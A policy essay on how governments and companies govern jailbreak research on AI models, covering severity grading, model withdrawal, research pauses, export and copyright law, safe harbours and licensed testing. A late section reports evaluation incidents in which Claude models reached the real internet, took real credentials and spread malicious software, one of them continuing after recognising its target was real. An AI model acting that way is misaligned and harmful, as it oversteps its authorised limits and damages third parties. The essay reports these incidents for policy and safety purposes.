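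In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is also modelled on the one used to score ordinary software flaws. A scale backed by several competitors is harder for any one of them to skew in its own favour, but all of them would benefit if it were lenient.

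CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the grading. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Those tests could have resolved the argument over the Amazon report. CNAS's four grading axes overlap with those in Anthropic's draft, but the draft does not separately score *depth*, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone.

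CNAS also proposes that the government match its response to the severity of the problem. It could ask for a repair, then for wider changes to the safeguards, then for identity checks on users, and cut off public access only in the worst cases. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. This is better than choosing between doing nothing and withdrawing the model, particularly for a jailbreak like Amazon's. In that case, promptly asking for a repair by a set deadline might have achieved the same result while Fable 5 kept running.

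Any score will still leave things out. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's computers than on a customer-service chatbot. For ordinary software, the US government for years set repair deadlines largely by a severity score from 0 to 10, and it has since replaced that rule with one that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw. If governments start withdrawing models by score, they could easily repeat the mistake of relying too heavily on one number.

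### Whether researchers will report more or less

The threat of withdrawal makes developers take reports more seriously. A developer that might ignore a stranger's email will read it carefully if the same findings could reach the Commerce Department. After the withdrawal, Anthropic opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, but it is much more open than the company's programme for chemical and biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure.

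The same threat may discourage some researchers from disclosing flaws. Many use these models in their own work and may not want to be responsible for everyone losing access over a minor flaw. Pliny the Liberator, who cited the political climate when withholding a technique in July, may be an early example. Such researchers might tell only the developer, which would be good for security if the developer acted on the report. But the government would then receive fewer reports, mostly from people who had a reason to want the product withdrawn.

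Competitors have a reason to want each other's products withdrawn. Nothing suggests that Amazon's researchers wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the withdrawal interrupted its own business. But if one unpublished report could force a product's withdrawal, companies would be tempted to use the rule against rivals. Requiring an independent team to reproduce the jailbreak first would remove most of that temptation.

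Developers' incentives may matter more than researchers', because developers decide how much outsiders can test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies may avoid documenting their models' dangers, in case the records help someone sue them. A company that expects a finding to shut down its product has a further reason not to look for problems, and to bind the testers it invites to secrecy. It may also stop describing its models' dangers frankly, now that Sacks has used Anthropic's warnings about Mythos to argue for the order.

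On the other hand, a developer that doesn't look for flaws may lose the product anyway if someone else finds them. A developer does better to find its flaws first if many outsiders are testing the system and are free to report what they find, but not looking is safer for the company if usage policies and confidentiality agreements keep outsiders away. Withdrawal therefore works best alongside open attack research, and a government that restricted the research would also weaken the threat of withdrawal.

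No count of jailbreak reports from before and after June 2026 seems to exist, so nobody can yet say which effect was larger. Much of the fear comes from not knowing what a report will lead to. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce", and a researcher deciding whether to report the next jailbreak cannot rely on it. If the government announced in advance how severe a finding must be to lead to a withdrawal, and who would confirm its severity, people could report minor findings without expecting to take a model offline.

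## What happened when research was restricted

A pause on attack research creates a *selection problem* because it stops only the people who obey it, and most of them would have reported what they found to the developer. People who want to misuse a model have no reason to obey the pause or report what they find.

Suppose 100 people are looking for a jailbreak in the travel assistant from the earlier example. Ninety would report it, and ten would use it to steal bookings. If everyone is equally likely to find it first, there is a 90% chance that the first finder reports it. If a pause leads 85 of the 90 honest searchers to stop, only 5 of the remaining 15 would report the jailbreak, so the chance falls to one in three.

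The calculation assumes that thieves search as well as researchers do, and many probably don't. If each thief is only a tenth as likely as a researcher to find the jailbreak, the chance that the first finder reports it falls from 99% to 83%. Thieves like these depend on copying other people's attacks. Partial restraint could therefore achieve a good deal, because only the fairly small number of capable people whose work everyone else copies would need to hold back. This reply is supported by *Claudini*, in which AI agents that combined published attacks did much worse without the full library.

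But copying is a reason to restrict publication. A ban on publishing would leave copiers with nothing to copy and still let honest people search for flaws, whereas a ban on searching would also stop the people most likely to warn the firm. The selection problem is therefore a strong objection to halting research but a much weaker one to delaying publication.

### Two pauses in influenza research

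Virologists have tried moratoria. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the studies without the methods.

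In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind so that governments could discuss them. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the scientists declared that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer for their rules.

The pause seems to have held, probably because few laboratories could do the work and the people who ran many of them had signed. But the existing results still became public. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared with their methods by the end of June, so others could learn how to do the earlier experiments while new ones were still paused.

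The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. The pause affected 21 existing projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing such proposals individually. Under that system, officials later let both Fouchier and Kawaoka resume their experiments.

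People also disagreed about what the funding pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a bat coronavirus project carried out partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics still dispute that decision. A pause on AI attack research would raise similar questions, such as whether a routine test of a chatbot's refusals counts as an attack.

Much less is known about what either pause achieved. The number of halted projects is a rough measure of how much the pauses disrupted research, but nobody can count the accidents they may have prevented. The exemptions suggest that the 2014 pause was too broad at first, since some of the affected work on MERS was meant to help develop treatments.

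American policy has since become stricter. A broader review policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a replacement. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for that replacement. The order also called for a plan for research that the government does not fund, which neither of the earlier American policies could control.

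Poste and Gillum (2023), in *Researchers hacked a lab's pathogen containment system*, complain that American rules on dual-use biology are vague, often cover only federally funded research, and do little about papers that scientists post online without a journal's approval. The funding limit matters for AI because private companies do so much of the work. Poste and Gillum's main example is a piece of attack research in which a university team broke into the system that keeps air from flowing out of a high-security laboratory, then posted a detailed account online. The study did not qualify for government review before publication.

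The team had included countermeasures, but Poste and Gillum doubted that laboratories and hospitals would install them before somebody used the attack. They suggested privately telling the equipment's manufacturers, government agencies and the professional association for biosafety instead of publishing. This would not have restricted the research itself.

### Where the comparison with viruses fails

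A dangerous virus can infect a laboratory worker and then spread through a city, even if the scientists who made it publish nothing. Pausing the experiments removes that risk for as long as the pause lasts. Most of the danger from a jailbreak comes from people other than the researcher getting hold of it, so the best argument for halting virus experiments gives little support to halting the search for jailbreaks.

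Somebody who reads a paper on influenza still needs a laboratory, materials and years of training to use it, whereas anyone who reads a working prompt can paste it into a chatbot and send it to a thousand friends for free. Publishing a prompt may therefore be more immediately useful to a criminal, though the harm it makes possible may be far smaller than a pandemic. Easy copying also makes secrecy fragile, because one person who breaks a moratorium can undo everybody else's restraint.

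Many more people can also look for attacks on AI systems than could work on making H5N1 more transmissible. A pause with 39 signatories could cover much of the H5N1 research, but one that size would barely affect a search that anyone with an account can join. A pause on attacking AI systems is much more likely to hold where the research needs something scarce, such as access to a model that a company has not released.

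### Export rules on "intrusion software"

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him apply for a licence before he sent it to *Science*. A much larger dispute over export controls on research soon followed in computer security.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need export licences. In December 2013 its members, then 41 countries, added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covered software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. Governments wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive regimes.

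The drafters tried to be careful by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They restricted the systems used to create, deliver or command it, and the technology for developing it. But a detailed explanation of how to exploit a new flaw could count as that technology, so a researcher in Ohio who emailed such an explanation to a software company in Germany might have needed a licence, even though the purpose was to get the flaw fixed.

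Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the controls, says in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the original version would have required licences for the urgent exchanges that incident response and vulnerability disclosure depend on. A team that finds an intruder in its network may need help from colleagues in several countries within hours, but a licence application can take weeks.

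The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and withdrew it after receiving hundreds of comments, nearly all of them critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo, which was meant to get flaws fixed, because Japan's version was legally difficult to comply with. Italy meanwhile gave a broad export licence to Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the controls, and revoked it only in 2016.

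The member countries amended the controls in December 2017 to exclude exchanges for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. American rules reflecting the change took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The controls caused trouble because they defined the controlled item by what it could do. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so such a definition will usually cover both. The amendment worked by exempting specific activities, and a law to pause attack research on AI would need a similar exemption for anyone who reports a flaw to the system's maker. *Policy Pulse* raises the same worry about a bill introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, warning that laws about "dangerous capability" have often covered the tools that researchers use to demonstrate flaws.

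Moussouris argues more broadly that excessive controls on dual-use technology only weaken the side that adopts them. She points to the 1990s, when American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition and browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. A narrower rule can avoid much of this damage. The 2017 wording still restricts some sales of intrusion tools but does much less harm to defenders than the original.

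### Terms of service and account bans

AI companies already restrict outside research through the contracts that customers accept when they open an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain that these terms prohibit much of the research on jailbreaks. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks the terms, or sue. The team knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts over work in the public interest. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem", and gave no refunds.

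A ban like this tends to deter honest researchers more than criminals, because researchers may depend on the same account for all their other work, while a criminal can open another with somebody else's credit card. Longpre and colleagues warn that the terms discourage honest people from studying flaws that malicious people are already exploiting. Researchers who continue may study milder attacks or share their results only with close contacts.

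Researchers may also choose their targets based on the risk of being banned. In 2024, most of the research was on models from Meta, whose Llama models anyone could run without an account, and from OpenAI, which often enforced its rules loosely. Other companies' products therefore got less outside testing, whether or not they were safer.

These observations come from informal conversations among people who did the research. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone deterred from starting. Nobody has a good estimate of how much work the terms prevented, but the steady supply of jailbreak papers suggests the terms redirected more research than they stopped.

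### Copyright law and hacking law

Researchers in the United States also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. AI models run on copyrighted software, so a company might argue that jailbreaking one violates this law. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 researchers asked for one covering tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy.

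According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the federal telecommunications agency said it would back a DMCA exemption for AI researchers like the existing one for security research. The Copyright Office refused the exemption, but its reason mostly helps researchers, because it found that the law probably does not apply to what they do.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three obstacles that researchers had described:

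- *Account bans.* Somebody who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials, which most courts do not regard as circumvention.
- *Rate limits*, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Slowing down to stay under the limit is closer to obeying it than to evading it.
- *Safeguards.* Filters and trained refusals do not control access to the model in the sense the law requires, because a "near infinite variety" of prompts gets past them in ordinary use.

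The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms was what held researchers back. An exemption from copyright law would not make a company reopen a closed account. The Office quoted the safe harbour paper, in which Longpre and colleagues had written that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers now have a good reply to anyone who threatens to sue them under section 1201 for using a jailbreak prompt. They still have no formal exemption, and breaking encryption or hacking a login system could violate the law.

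The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers and allows private lawsuits, which creates a legal risk for people who test AI models. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company tried to get claims dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop companies from suing. It may also not cover tests for problems that are not obviously about security, such as discrimination.

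### What a safe harbour would change

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two promises. The first is a *legal safe harbour*, under which a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their work. The researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

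A *technical safe harbour* would protect the researcher's account. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts, so universities or non-profits would vet people in advance. A company that did not want this arrangement could instead run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

These promises would do almost the opposite of a pause. They would encourage people who are willing to report flaws, and would require them to coordinate disclosure in order to be protected. Criminals could pose as researchers, but Longpre and colleagues answer that anyone who misused a flaw would lose protection. That condition works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, since a criminal may already have the harmful answers by the time anyone reviews the case. Vetting researchers in advance is therefore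 safer for the most dangerous subjects, even though it excludes more people.

A company's promise would also not protect anyone from prosecution, and some material is illegal to produce even in a test, so only governments can solve this problem.

Protection for outside researchers is still patchy at the end of 2026. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic created an open channel for cyber jailbreaks after the government order against Fable 5. But developers' usage policies still generally forbid outside attack research.

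The law has changed little. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore last until October 2030. The first comments on new or wider exemptions are due on December 7, 2026. In Britain, some members of the House of Lords proposed requiring the government to report on whether security researchers need a legal defence against hacking charges. The proposal would not itself create a defence, and the committee had not reached it by early September, according to *Policy Pulse*.

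### Anthropic's pause on outside cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models, for reasons explained in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 23, the company began searching old test records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found some the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.

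A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for Anthropic, built the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, although the models were told in the prompt that it was not.

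In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database of several hundred records. It recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online, where 15 real systems ran it. The third model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that outside evaluations had already resumed after a pause. Reuters reported the same day that the pause had lasted "several weeks", and it can't have lasted more than 39 days. *Policy Pulse* gave the false impression that Anthropic paused outside testing in the first week of September, just as OpenAI and Google announced powerful new hacking abilities.

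The pause was also narrow. It covered outside tests of the hacking skills of models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own tests of this kind and suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company wanted time to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. None of this prevented outsiders from testing the safeguards of Claude models already on sale, so it was hardly a pause on attack research in the usual sense.

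Testing resumed under new conditions. Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now run them in a hardened environment, without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. They should also check that the exercise can be solved, because models given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. The partners must state in the prompt what is off limits, and a monitor must end the run if the model crosses those limits.

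These conditions resemble the safety rules of a virus laboratory because a model that can hack, unlike a prompt, can sometimes escape from a test. Stopping tests of this kind removes a danger that would exist even if nobody published anything.

The pause was short because Anthropic knew what had gone wrong and could fix it. The company also controlled access to the models, so no tester could ignore the pause. A general pause on attacking deployed systems would have neither advantage.

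*Policy Pulse* objects that the new conditions narrow outside evaluation just as models are becoming more dangerous. Small organisations may struggle to provide live monitoring and two layers of isolation, and Anthropic said in a later statement that some of its measures go further than the incidents might strictly require. But a group that cannot keep a hacking model off the internet probably should not be testing one. The better remedy would be for Anthropic to lend small testers a secure environment.

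### Licensed and open testing

The new conditions are a private form of licensing, and a government could set up a public one. Licensing would avoid part of the selection problem by letting approved testers keep searching for flaws. Its success would depend on how many flaws they find, how freely they can report them, and what escapes from the tests.

Open testing has broader coverage, at least for systems the public can use. For instance, outside researchers discovered that safeguards could fail in languages with little written material online, which a small team of English-speaking specialists might not have tested. Licensed testers can see more of each system, but there are never many of them. *Policy Pulse* notes that OpenAI and Google now give their strongest hacking tools only to vetted defenders, without publishing who qualifies, and that such lists leave out independent researchers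 and volunteers. Licences to attack AI systems could easily go to the same few organisations.

Licensed testers are also less independent if the company chooses them. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes, and some applicants never received an answer. They propose letting universities or public bodies choose instead, as the University of Michigan already does for researchers who want data from Meta's social networks. Under their proposal, each institution would have its own access keys, so the company could trace misuse to the institution that had approved the researcher. This would be an improvement, unless a company accepted only institutions that it expected to be friendly. Government licences would avoid that problem but might expose testers to political pressure.

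Licensing seems most useful for preventing leaks. A tester bound by confidentiality is less likely to post a jailbreak online, while open testing spreads attacks among people nobody has checked. But licensed testers often work with models that lack their usual protections, which are far more dangerous than a jailbreak. Such models reached real companies in Irregular's environment, and Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they did.

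Licensing is therefore justified and enforceable for tests on unreleased models with their safeguards removed, because these tests are risky and few people have access to the models. Anyone with an account, including criminals, can already attack a public chatbot, so requiring a licence to test one would mostly stop law-abiding researchers.
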